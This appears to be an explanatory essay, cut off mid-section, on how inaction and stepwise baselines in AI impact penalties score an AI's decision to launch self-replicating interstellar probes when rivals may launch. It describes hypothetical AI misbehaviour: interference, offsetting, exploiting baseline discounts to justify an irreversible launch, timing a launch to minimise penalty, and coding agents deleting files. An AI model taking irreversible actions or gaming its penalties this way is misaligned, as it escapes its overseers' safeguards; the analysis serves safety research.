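# Inaction and stepwise baselines for AI impact penalties when rivals are expected to launch interstellar probes

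## Impact penalties and the decision to launch a probe

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes the world. They measure that change against a baseline, which is a description of how things would otherwise go. Researchers proposed these penalties to keep AI systems from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid, and have mostly tested them in small simulated worlds containing vases, boxes and conveyor belts.

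A self-replicating interstellar probe flies to another star, builds copies of itself from material it finds there and sends them on, so a single launch could in principle lead to a settled galaxy. An impact penalty would normally discourage an AI from launching one. If rivals will probably launch their own probes, however, a forecast of the world without the AI's launch already includes a settled galaxy, and the launch changes little relative to that forecast. Whether the penalty still discourages the launch depends on which baseline the designers chose.

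No published paper appears to address this exact case, so the 100-system example below illustrates it by applying general research on side effects to invented numbers.

### Why penalise impact at all

Reward functions leave out things their designers care about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible while a vase stands in the shortest path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the agent walks into the vase and breaks it. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also need separate penalties for everything else the agent might damage. An impact penalty replaces these with a single term that penalizes disruption in general.

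Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review why impact penalties might make very capable AI systems safer. A powerful AI might cause an existential catastrophe in pursuit of its goal, which would be a large change to the world whatever the goal was. "Change little" may also be an easier objective to give a machine than the full range of human values. They cite a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Making the strawberries takes enormous power, and an impact penalty is an attempt to ensure that the AI does nothing else with it.

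Today's software agents cause the same problem on a smaller scale. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) introduces the term "harmful success" for runs in which a coding agent finishes its task but also does harm, such as deleting unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and found a violation rate of 38.8% on those with ambiguous instructions. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of incidents with coding assistants, 31.1% of the incidents involved data loss. Because the sample consists of failures, it shows that the damage is often hard to undo, but not how often assistants fail.

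Designers could forbid irreversible changes outright, but a strict ban goes wrong as soon as the task requires one. An agent whose task is an omelette has to break eggs. Krakovna and colleagues therefore put a price on impact, and at each time step the agent receives

total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation between the actual state and the baseline, and β is the weight of the impact penalty relative to the task reward. With a sensible β, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

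### Three baselines and a measure

Designers can choose s′ and d in the formula separately. Two of the three standard baselines also need a definition of doing nothing. An agent that does nothing for one step takes a noop, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner takes a noop when it sits still for a second.

The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the AI began, so s′ is always s₀. Suppose a kitchen robot is switched on when there is a sandwich on the table, and someone then eats the sandwich. The robot is penalised because the world has changed irreversibly since it was switched on, even though it didn't cause the change. It could have avoided the penalty by taking the sandwich away. Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent moved a dish off the conveyor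 belt before a hungry customer could eat it. They call it interference, which means stopping changes that others would have made because the AI would be penalised for them.

The inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be now if the AI had done nothing since the start. The owner eats the sandwich in that world too, so the robot is no longer penalised for it. A different problem arises when a vase is about to slide off a shelf and the robot earns a reward for catching it. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and the robot is penalised for it at every later step. Once the robot has collected the reward, it has a reason to put the vase back on the edge and let it fall. This is called offsetting, which means undoing or counterbalancing one's own earlier effects to bring the world back towards the baseline.

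Authors define "done nothing" slightly differently. In an earlier proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) imagined a world in which nobody ever turns the AI on, whereas Krakovna and colleagues imagine one in which the AI takes only noops. The difference hardly matters in a kitchen, but it could matter with rivals. If a competitor hurries because the AI exists, a forecast with an idle AI should include that effect, while a forecast without the AI should not. The no-AI world also has uses outside impact penalties. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) counts an agent as harmful if people get less value than they would with no agent deployed.

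The stepwise baseline compares the world with how it would be if the AI had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its last one. A robot that opens the front door to fetch the groceries is penalized when it opens the door. One step later, the open door is part of the baseline, so leaving it open adds no further penalty. This removes the incentive to offset earlier effects, along with any reason the penalty might have given the robot to close the door again. Naiff and Goel use the same door example to argue that some offsetting is desirable. Because many effects arrive late, the stepwise baseline also needs inaction rollouts, which predict what would follow from a given state if the AI did nothing from then on.

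The deviation measure turns the difference between the actual world and the baseline into a number. A measure based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline state gives the same maximum value for one broken vase as for a hundred, so once the robot has broken one, the penalty no longer discourages it from breaking the rest. Krakovna and colleagues prefer measures that grow with the damage, for instance by averaging over all the states that the agent has made harder to reach.

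### What a self-replicating probe could do

The literature on interstellar travel often calls these machines von Neumann probes. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong, who also worked on low-impact AI, and Sandberg (2013) distinguish the replicator, which copies itself, from the probe, which is the replicator plus the rockets and other equipment that carry it to its destination. Even a small launch is consequential because the probes copy themselves. If every probe leads to two, 38 doublings produce more probes than the Milky Way has stars (roughly 250 billion). Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, says that expansion would require "exactly one probe", assuming that technology allows self-reproducing spacecraft, travel near the speed of light over cosmological distances, and sufficiently detailed instructions.

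Armstrong and Sandberg do not rely on one probe. They ask what it would take to send probes from the Solar System to every galaxy within reach. Their method is exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people can eventually copy whatever nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and can automate any task. Machines then take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which powers the launches. The figures depend on the rocket that slows the probe down at its destination and, above all, on the mass of the replicator:

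| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch time is how long the entire output of the swarm would have to go into launching, assuming collectors are one-third efficient and launchers one-half. The six hours in the paper's title is the launch time for a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg justify that mass partly by comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. The 500-ton figure comes from a conservative 1980 design. They consider their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. If there were ten times as many large dust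 particles, travel beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would become problematic.

Other estimates differ widely. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) extrapolates computing trends to the 2050s and estimates that a probe with the computing power of a human brain would weigh hundreds of tons, close to Armstrong and Sandberg's upper bound. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), a hypothesis paper by an independent researcher, considers only expansion within the Galaxy and assumes a 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Each probe would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and take about 10 million years to cross the Galactic disk, which is under 0.1% of the Galaxy's age. Nobody has tested any of these numbers. In all of these estimates,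 the main obstacles are travel time and engineering, and energy is a minor one for a civilisation with industry in space.

### Recall, rivals and restraint

Ivliev assumes that the launcher keeps the authority to terminate every node of the network. This is physically possible for slow probes, since a radio signal travels a hundred times faster than a craft at 1% of light speed and would overtake it. But the signal works only if every copy still obeys it, perhaps after millions of years of copying. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in the 1980s that uncontrolled replicators could become an infection of the Galaxy. Olson replies that there seems to be no fundamental barrier to protecting the instructions from random mutation. Even perfect obedience might not be enough for fast probes. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the expansion of the universe lets a craft near light speed, aimed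 at the most distant galaxies, permanently escape any later pursuer. An AI considering a launch should therefore treat it as possibly irreversible.

The same authors give the best-known argument for going first. In it, each civilisation would be content with an empty universe but fears that another will seize galaxies and use them for bad ends. Each knows that the others reason in the same way. Launching takes few resources and waiting is risky, so each concludes that it should claim the universe first, if only to fill it with dormant police probes. Such a launch, made before an expected rival launch, is a preemptive launch. Olson adds the assumption that all expanding civilisations reach the same technological ceiling, so no latecomer can retake an occupied region.

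It is less clear how much of this applies to rivals on one planet. Armstrong and Sandberg's first-mover advantage concerns older and younger civilisations, with up to billions of years between them. Two rivals on Earth might launch a few years apart, and the faster probe could win regardless of the order. A probe travelling at 1% of light speed would take 10,000 years to reach a star 100 light-years away. A competitor's probe travelling at 10% could leave 5,000 years later and still arrive 4,000 years earlier. Launching first matters most when both sides have similar probes and whoever holds a system can defend it.

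Some researchers expect expansion to be slow or not to happen at all. Ivliev surveys their main positions and disagrees with much of what they say. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will leave large decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in galactic expansion if the motives for it are prestige and romance. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed that civilisations which grow too fast collapse, so those that survive expand slowly or stay home. In Geoffrey Landis's model, settlement spreads patchily and leaves whole regions empty.

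Olson, like Armstrong and Sandberg, gives the usual reply that restraint has to be nearly universal to keep the stars empty, because one exception is enough. For example, if ten rivals act independently and each has a 15% chance of ever launching, the chance that at least one launches is about 80%. But independence is a strong assumption. If Popov is right, the rivals' AIs might all decline for the same reason, and in that case the chance of at least one launch would be much closer to 15%.

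### Where the technology and the penalties stand

No one can currently build such a probe. In 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg judged self-replication, planet-scale engineering and relativistic spacecraft to be beyond human capability. In June 2026, Ivliev still described current work on manufacturing in space and using local materials as early precursors. He finds recent company plans for data centres in orbit encouraging, but concedes that these are commercial ambitions and that nobody has validated the engineering.

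Impact penalties exist mainly in research. No deployed AI system is publicly known to use a general impact penalty, though developers publish only part of how they train their models. Some current training uses narrower penalties, and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes deductions for overlong answers, format violations and faulty tool calls. The length penalty uses the length of other successful answers to the same prompt as its reference point and does not depend on the state of the outside world.

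In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) tested a penalty modelled on attainable utility on language-model agents. Attainable utility is how well an AI could achieve a given goal from a given state if it tried. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and is penalised only for negative changes. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), measures based on which states remain reachable can miss a bystander's loss of power, because a state may stay reachable even though the bystander's own actions no longer lead there.

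### The 100-system example

The example reduces the launch decision to a few numbers:

- 100 star systems are untouched when the AI makes its decision.
- A rival launches with probability p = 0.8 unless someone stops it.
- Any launch, whether by the AI or by the rival, ends with all 100 systems occupied.
- The AI's task reward for launching is 0.3.
- β = 1.
- The deviation d is the absolute difference between the expected share of systems eventually occupied in the actual world and the same share in the baseline.

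The example compares forecasts of the final outcome, because a probe changes almost nothing in the first minutes after launch and a comparison of present states would barely penalize it. The deviation, d, ranges from 0 to 1. If the AI's choice leads to an expected share of 100% and the baseline forecast is 60%, d is 0.4.

Several of these simplifications are questionable. On Landis's account, expansion could be patchy and leave many of the 100 systems empty, contrary to the third assumption. The measure also doesn't account for who occupies a system or what they do with it, so a galaxy of nature reserves scores the same as a galaxy of factories. The reward of 0.3 isn't based on any real task. It is less than the full penalty of 1 but more than a small penalty.

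Without rivals (p = 0), the penalty works as its designers intend. If the AI stays idle, all 100 systems stay empty, so d and the AI's total are both 0. If it launches, the expected share goes from 0 to 100%, so d is 1 and the AI's total is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. All three baselines give these results because all 100 systems end up empty in each: the world at the start, the world where the AI is always idle, and the world where it only skips the launch.

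## How an inaction baseline discounts a launch that a rival would make anyway

Adding the rival to the example changes the inaction baseline from an empty galaxy to one in which the expected share of filled systems is 80%. If the AI does nothing from the start, there is an 80% chance that the rival launches and all 100 systems fill up, and a 20% chance that they all stay empty.

If the AI refrains from launching, the actual forecast is also 80%, so d is 0 and the AI's total is 0. If it launches, the expected share rises to 100%, d is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the total is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Since 0.1 is more than 0, the AI launches. Without the rival, the same launch scored −0.7.

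For any rival forecast p, launching costs 1 − p. The AI launches whenever this cost is below its reward of 0.3, which means whenever p is above 0.7:

| Rival forecast p | Cost of launching | Total if the AI launches | Total if it refrains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.7 | 0 | Refrain |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | Refrain |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | Launch |
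| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | Launch |

The penalty, 1 − p, is the probability that the galaxy would stay empty without the AI's launch. At p = 0.8, the launch leaves the final share unchanged in four cases out of five. In the fifth, it fills 100 systems that would otherwise have stayed empty. Because the measure averages over these cases, a one-in-five chance of changing all 100 systems carries the same penalty as changing 20 for certain.

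The penalty is too small to prevent this launch, but it doesn't reward it. Refraining incurs no penalty and launching incurs some, so the AI launches only because of the task reward. With a reward of 0, launching at p = 0.8 would score −0.2 and the AI would refrain. Even at p = 1, it would only be indifferent. An AI without an impact penalty would launch for any positive reward, so the penalised AI is always at least as restrained.

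Whether a launch earns any task reward depends on the AI's goal. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015, posted in 2017) point out that a powerful AI told to make paperclips could start colonisation projects on other planets to use their resources. They want designers to cap the task reward so that the AI never accepts a large penalty in exchange for a large gain. But a cap doesn't help much here, because the rival's expected launch makes the penalty small.

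Designers could raise β instead. To block the launch, β has to be greater than 0.3/(1 − p), which is 1.5 at p = 0.8, 3 at p = 0.9 and 30 at p = 0.99. A β that blocks the launch today could therefore stop blocking it when a rival gets close to launching, even if the AI hasn't changed. A large β also increases the penalty on the AI's ordinary work. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that there might be no safe range between doing nothing and doing something dangerous. Overman and Bayati adjust the weight while the agent is running and can guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. That guarantee is useful for an agent that takes thousands of small actions, but less useful for a first launch, which happens only once.

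The calculations so far assume that the penalty for refraining is exactly 0, which depends on how the designers compute d. Naiff and Goel note that the baseline state is a random variable when the world is uncertain. The 100-system example compares two expected shares, but Naiff and Goel give another option, the expected distance between the actual state and the random baseline. Suppose the designers use this distance and simulate the rival's decision separately in the actual and baseline worlds. Even if the AI stays idle, the rival might launch in one simulation and not the other, which happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The penalty for refraining is then 0.32, while the penalty for launching is still 0.2, so the AI gets a lower penalty if it launches. The same is true for every p between 0.5 and 1. Designers can bring the penalty for refraining back to 0 by using the same simulated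 decision in both worlds.

### The same launch under Armstrong and Levinstein's measure

Armstrong and Levinstein measure impact with probabilities. X is the event that the AI gets switched on, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. To make ¬X a real possibility, they imagine that the switch-on signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. One of their penalties is the largest gap between the probabilities of any outcome with the AI on and off:

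R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

V_w describes a possible world w by the values of chosen variables. The proposal is to use millions or billions of these, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, so that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. The example needs only one variable, whether the 100 systems end up occupied.

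If the AI launches whenever it is on, the probability of "occupied" is 1 with the AI on and 0.8 with it off. For "empty", the probabilities are 0 and 0.2. Both gaps are 0.2, so R is 0.2, the same as d. The two measures agree because the example has only two possible outcomes.

Assuming that a second AI is inactive, the same paper gives "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes" as an example of a concept that a low-impact AI might form. But when a rival will probably fill the universe anyway, the AI's penalty for doing so is only 0.2 under the formula above.

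Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probabilities, but note that designers might prefer a comparison based on what switching the AI on causes. The difference matters if, for example, the builders switch the AI on only when a rival seems ready to launch. An AI that is off would then be a sign that no rival is close, and the predicted chance of a rival launch given ¬X would be too low, even though switching the AI on doesn't make anyone launch. The gas avoids this problem because it blocks the signal at random, so a blocked signal carries no information about rivals.

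### Late rivals and numerous rivals

If the designers count how long the two worlds differ as well as the final outcome, going first incurs a penalty even when a rival is certain to follow. Krakovna and colleagues compare predicted futures step by step and give step j the weight (1 − γ)γʲ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Later steps count for less, and the weights add up to 1. They introduced these weights for the stepwise baseline, but designers could use them with an inaction baseline too.

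Suppose a rival is certain to launch k steps after the AI, and ignore travel time, so that a launch fills all 100 systems at once. The actual world and the baseline then differ completely for k steps and not at all afterwards. The cost of going first is the sum of the first k weights:

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − γᵏ

With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, the penalty 1 − γᵏ is about 0.096, so the AI nets about 0.2 after subtracting it from the reward of 0.3. Launching stays worthwhile for a head start of up to 35 steps. If the rival launches after k steps only with probability p, the penalty becomes 1 − pγᵏ. For p = 0.8 and k = 10, that is about 0.28, so the AI still launches, but it nets only about 0.02.

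Waiting lowers the penalty for launching, because a head start of one step incurs a penalty of only 0.01. If the reward goes to whoever launches first and the AI knows the rival's launch date, the AI does best by launching one step before the rival, so the penalty delays the launch but doesn't prevent it.

If both probes take T steps to arrive, every difference occurs T steps later, which multiplies the penalty by γᵀ. With one-year steps, γ = 0.99 and a flight of 10,000 years, that factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the penalty for a launch would be practically zero even without a rival. Designers who want the penalty to cover interstellar launches need a γ extremely close to 1, or they need to compare final outcomes, as the 100-system example does.

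The probability p can be high even if no single rival is likely to launch. If each of the ten independent rivals in the earlier case has a 20% chance of launching, p is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, and the AI's penalty for launching is about 0.11. Six such rivals would raise p above the threshold of 0.7, but five would not.

The result again depends heavily on whether the rivals' chances are independent. Suppose all ten rivals need a solution to the same engineering problem, there is a 50% chance that a solution exists, and each rival has a 40% chance of launching if it does. Each rival's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one launches drops to about 0.5, and the AI refrains from launching. To estimate p, the AI therefore has to know how the rivals' chances are correlated, and any error in p carries over into the penalty.

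### What counts as doing nothing

The 80% forecast describes a world where the AI does nothing, which can mean either that nobody ever switches it on or that it takes only noops. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that these differ because an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. Marklund and colleagues model the two separately, with one set of transition probabilities for each action the agent can take and another set for a world with no agent.

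Suppose first that the AI's existence alarms its rivals. They would launch with probability 0.3 if nobody had ever switched the AI on, but 0.8 if it sits idle. Suppose instead that its existence deters them, because they expect it to retaliate. They would then launch with probability 0.8 if nobody had ever switched it on, but only 0.1 if it sits idle. In both cases, a launch by the AI still leads to 100 occupied systems.

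| Effect of the AI's existence | Baseline | Cost of launching | Cost of staying idle | Decision with a reward of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms rivals | Takes only noops | 0.2 | 0 | Launch |
| Alarms rivals | Never switched on | 0.7 | 0.5 | Launch |
| Deters rivals | Takes only noops | 0.9 | 0 | Refrain |
| Deters rivals | Never switched on | 0.2 | 0.7 | Launch |

When the AI alarms its rivals, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the decision. The AI's existence has already moved the forecast from 30% to 80%, so the never-switched-on baseline raises the penalties for launching and staying idle by the same amount. The penalty for launching is therefore still 0.2 higher than the penalty for staying idle.

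When the AI deters its rivals, the two baselines lead to opposite decisions. An idle AI still deters them, so the galaxy is mostly empty in the noop baseline and launching incurs a large penalty. In the never-switched-on baseline, the rivals are not deterred and the galaxy is probably settled. If the AI stays idle, the actual galaxy is probably empty, which is a large deviation from that baseline. The AI can reduce its penalty by launching, so it has an incentive to launch even without a task reward.

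As a precaution in both cases, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting the AI in a sealed environment so that people outside can't see whether it is active. Its existence would then have little effect, and any visible impact would come from its decisions. But an AI able to launch interstellar probes would be hard to hide.

The noop baseline has its own problem with deterrence if the rivals are afraid of something the AI does. Suppose they stay home only because the AI monitors their launch sites. An AI that takes only noops doesn't monitor anything, so the rivals launch in that baseline too. The penalty for the AI's own launch is then discounted to 0.2, as if the galaxy were already mostly lost, even though the rivals would probably stay home as long as the AI kept monitoring them.

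The AI's own builders may also contribute to p. Armstrong and Levinstein observe in a footnote that if the AI fails to switch on, people will probably try again. Suppose there is no outside rival, but the builders have a 90% chance of starting a replacement, which would launch. The expected share in the world where the first AI is never switched on is then 90%, so its penalty for launching is only 0.1. Adding an outside rival with p = 0.8 would reduce the penalty to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

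The noop baseline doesn't solve this, because an AI that sits idle for months looks broken and its owners would probably replace it. Armstrong and Levinstein think designers could prevent the AI from taking later attempts into account, but they leave the details to other work. The designers would also have to decide what counts as a later attempt. A repaired copy of the same AI clearly counts, but it is less clear whether next year's model from the same company would.

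### When inaction is itself a launch

Lindner and colleagues warn that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an AI is driving a car on a highway and stops acting, the car will probably crash. Even inaction from the start can be dangerous if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

The same could happen at a launch site where probes leave automatically unless an operator postpones the countdown every day. If an AI takes over the site and does nothing, the probes leave, so the baseline is a fully settled galaxy even without rivals. The AI receives no penalty for letting the countdown run out, but it receives the full penalty of 1 for preventing the launch.

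Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe and use it in place of inaction, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes something similar for software agents that pay an insurance charge for risky actions. A contract assigns each action a safe default in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or preparing a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice. The charge is based on how much riskier the action is than its default. Fixing the default in advance stops the operator from choosing whichever one gives the lowest charge.

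The contract could make postponing the countdown the default at the launch site. The AI would then be penalized for letting the probes leave, not for stopping them. But a fixed default specifies only what the AI does in the baseline, and the rivals still act as they would have anyway. If the loss is the expected share of occupied systems and a rival launches with probability 0.8, the penalty for the AI's launch is still 0.2.

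### The baseline as a filter

Krakovna gives a good reason to include the rivals' behaviour in the baseline, in replies to comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's username). A commenter, adamShimi, asked whether an impact measure should also judge the baseline, because an AI should act differently when the default is bad. Krakovna replied that the baseline only describes the default course of events and doesn't judge how things ought to go. Its purpose is to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. Without this filter, the AI would have a reason to interfere with other people's actions, as in the sushi restaurant. With probes, that could mean attacking a rival's launch site.

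Krakovna also argued that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. For rival launches, someone would have to decide whether a settled galaxy is good or bad before the penalty could work. She drew a comparison with an AI that nobody ever deploys. If someone dies, the death isn't the AI's responsibility or part of its impact.

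This defence is convincing for an AI that stays idle while a rival launches, but much less so for an AI that launches its own probe, because that AI causes the launch. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of dying from an illness this week, and someone poisons him. The poisoner has raised the chance of death by only 20 percentage points compared with the default, but few people would treat this as only a fraction of a murder. The fact that something would probably have happened anyway doesn't justify doing it. An inaction baseline can't distinguish causing a launch from allowing one, because it compares outcomes regardless of who caused them.

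Designers who care only about how many star systems end up occupied could accept this discount, because the weight 1 − p is the probability that the launch makes a difference. They would still have to be comfortable with an irreversible action based on a forecast of what others will do. Designers who think an AI is responsible for its own actions, whatever others would have done, need a different penalty.

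The discount also depends on measuring impact in absolute terms. Marklund and colleagues measure how catastrophic an outcome is relative to the gap between the value people would get with no agent deployed and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Suppose an empty galaxy is worth 1, a settled one is worth 0, and the unrelated course of events is also worth 0. At p = 0.8, the world without the agent has an expected value of 0.2, which the agent's launch reduces to 0. That loss is the entire gap, so on this relative scale the launch is as bad as one without rivals, and the same holds for every p below 1.

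A penalty on this scale would remove the discount, but it would be very sensitive to small changes in risk when p is high. At p = 0.99, the expected value without the agent is 0.01. If publishing useful research on rocket engines made a rival's launch half a percentage point more likely, it would be penalized half as much as a catastrophe.

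## How a stepwise baseline scores the same launch

A stepwise baseline penalises the AI only for the difference its latest action makes. *Attainable Utility Preservation* introduces this baseline to avoid penalising the same action many times, which an inaction baseline can do. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, partly for this reason and partly because it always gives doing nothing a penalty of zero.

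If the AI received the inaction penalty of 0.2 at every step after a launch, the penalties would total 0.4 after two steps, more than the reward of 0.3. The 100-system example avoids this by comparing final outcomes once. Vika describes a similar version, in which designers compute a single penalty at the start from two forecasts, one where the AI follows its policy and one where it does nothing. Stepwise penalties add up from one action to the next.

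### One step after the launch

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline compares only present states. One step after the launch, the probes have barely left, so no system is occupied in either the actual world or the baseline. That makes d 0 and the AI's total 0.3, so the AI launches. It would launch for any positive reward and any rival forecast. Even with no rivals, when the full penalty should be 1, its penalty is 0.

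The AI also receives no penalty when the probes reach their first star, because the baseline is then a world in which it launched them long ago and skipped only its most recent action. The probes arrive in that world too. Vika gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, a broken vase is the default outcome.

This simple form can still work well when harm is immediate. Tong and colleagues tested a stepwise penalty without rollouts in small grid worlds where water vats stood in the agent's way. In the most basic one, adding the penalty to the task reward raised the share of vats that survived from 3.8% to 99.5%. But smashing a vat takes a single step, so the result is little evidence of how the penalty handles delayed effects. Their measure also accounts for the future, because it estimates how much reward the agent could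 still collect under randomly generated goals. An irreversible launch might lower some of those estimates at once. The 100-system example counts occupied systems instead, so it needs an explicit forecast.

### Adding inaction rollouts

Krakovna and colleagues add that forecast with inaction rollouts. They start from the actual state and from the baseline state, predict what follows from each if the agent does nothing more, and compare the predictions. For the launch, the predictions are:

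- From the actual state, the probes are already on their way and fill all 100 systems.
- From the baseline state, the AI has sent no probes, but the rival launches with probability 0.8, so the expected share is 80%.

Under the stepwise baseline, the deviation is 0.2 and the total is 0.1, so the AI launches. The inaction baseline gave the same numbers, including the discount for what a rival would do anyway. The two must agree here because the AI hasn't acted before, so doing nothing since the start is the same as skipping only this step.

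Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model of the environment in their experiments, and their shortcut for computing rollouts assumes that the same action always leads to the same result. Nobody has a perfect model of a rival. Designers would have to average over many simulated futures to get the penalty of 0.2. With one simulation, the penalty would be 0 if the simulated rival launched and 1 if it didn't, so the AI would launch with probability 0.8 instead of always launching.

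The penalty also depends on the length of the rollout. Krakovna and colleagues describe an earlier version by Turner and co-authors that compares the two rollouts at a single later date, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Suppose the rival, if it launches at all, does so 10 years after the AI, and ignore travel time. After 5 years, 100 systems are occupied in one rollout and none in the other, so the penalty is 1 and the AI refrains. If the comparison is made after 20 years instead, the penalty is 0.2 and the AI launches.

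A short rollout might therefore look like an easy way to remove the discount. It stops working once the probes need time to travel. If each side's probes take 1,000 years to fill the systems, the results are:

| Date of the comparison | Share with the AI's launch | Expected share without it | Penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 | Launch |
| From year 1,000 until just before year 1,010 | 100% | 0% | 1 | Refrain |
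| Year 1,010 or later | 100% | 80% | 0.2 | Launch |

The penalty stops the launch only if designers compare the rollouts at a date within one particular decade, and they can't pick that decade without knowing the rival's timetable. They could avoid choosing a single date by comparing the rollouts at every date, with the discount weights described earlier, but then distant effects would again hardly count.

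Lindner and colleagues have a different objection to inaction rollouts. The forecast assumes that the agent stops after the action, so an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. They suggest using the agent's own policy for the rollout from the actual state. If probes need three days of steering after ignition to avoid falling back to Earth, an inaction rollout gives ignition a penalty of 0, because the forecast is that the probes fall back. The penalty of 0.2 comes with the last steering correction, after which the probes can fly on their own.

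If the rollout follows the AI's own policy, ignition incurs a penalty of 0.2 right away. Every later correction incurs the same penalty, because skipping it and then doing nothing would lose the probes. This would penalize the AI several times for one launch, which the stepwise baseline was supposed to prevent.

### When the rival changes its mind

The two baselines can also differ without any action by the AI. Suppose the AI has been idle for a year when the rival goes bankrupt and scraps its probe programme. The rival forecast drops from 0.8 to 0, and the galaxy will now stay empty unless the AI launches.

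A stepwise baseline accounts for this automatically because its rollouts start from the latest actual state, in which the rival has already given up. The expected share is 100% with a launch and 0% without one. The penalty for launching is therefore 1, which brings the total to −0.7, so the AI does not launch.

An inaction baseline starts from when the AI began. If the designers made their forecast then and never revised it, the baseline share is still 80%. Launching leads to a share of 100% and a penalty of 0.2. Refraining leads to an empty galaxy, which is now 80 percentage points from the baseline, and a penalty of 0.8. The AI would launch even without a task reward, because launching reduces its penalty by 0.6.

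The fault lies in the old forecast, not the inaction baseline itself. The AI did nothing during that year, so the rival would also have gone bankrupt in the baseline world. If the designers update the forecast with what they now know, the baseline share is 0%. The penalty is then 1 for launching and 0 for refraining, as with the stepwise baseline.

Lindner and colleagues discuss a proposal that bears on this, which they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. In a chaotic environment, a single predicted course of events soon differs from what actually happens, even if the agent has done nothing important. They suggest comparing probabilities instead, averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. In 2021 they knew of no one who had turned the idea into a working method. Applied strictly to the bankrupt rival, it would average over the bankruptcy as if nobody had heard of it, and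 both forecasts would keep the original probability of 0.8:

| What the designers revise after the bankruptcy | Cost of launching | Cost of refraining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the forecast for the actual world | 0.2 | 0.8 | Launch |
| Neither forecast | 0.2 | 0 | Launch |
| Both forecasts | 1 | 0 | Refrain |

Averaging makes more sense for next year's weather, which nobody can know, than for a bankruptcy that everyone has read about. The designers could average only over what is still unknown, and the AI would then refrain.

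Revising an inaction baseline gets harder once the AI has acted, because the designers have to work out which news the AI caused. The stepwise baseline doesn't require this because, as Vika points out, it depends only on the previous state, not on the path that led there.

Up-to-date forecasts don't always stop the AI from launching, though, because the rival could bluff. If the rival has a 20% chance of launching but convinces the AI that the chance is 90%, the AI computes a penalty of 0.1 for its own launch and goes ahead. With the true probability, the penalty would have been 0.8 and the AI would not have launched.

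### Preparations that alarm the rival

The AI's own behaviour can change the rival forecast too. Suppose the rival would launch with probability 0.2 if the AI stayed idle. The AI builds a launch site, the rival sees it and hurries, and p rises to 0.9. Then the AI launches. With inaction rollouts, the stepwise costs are:

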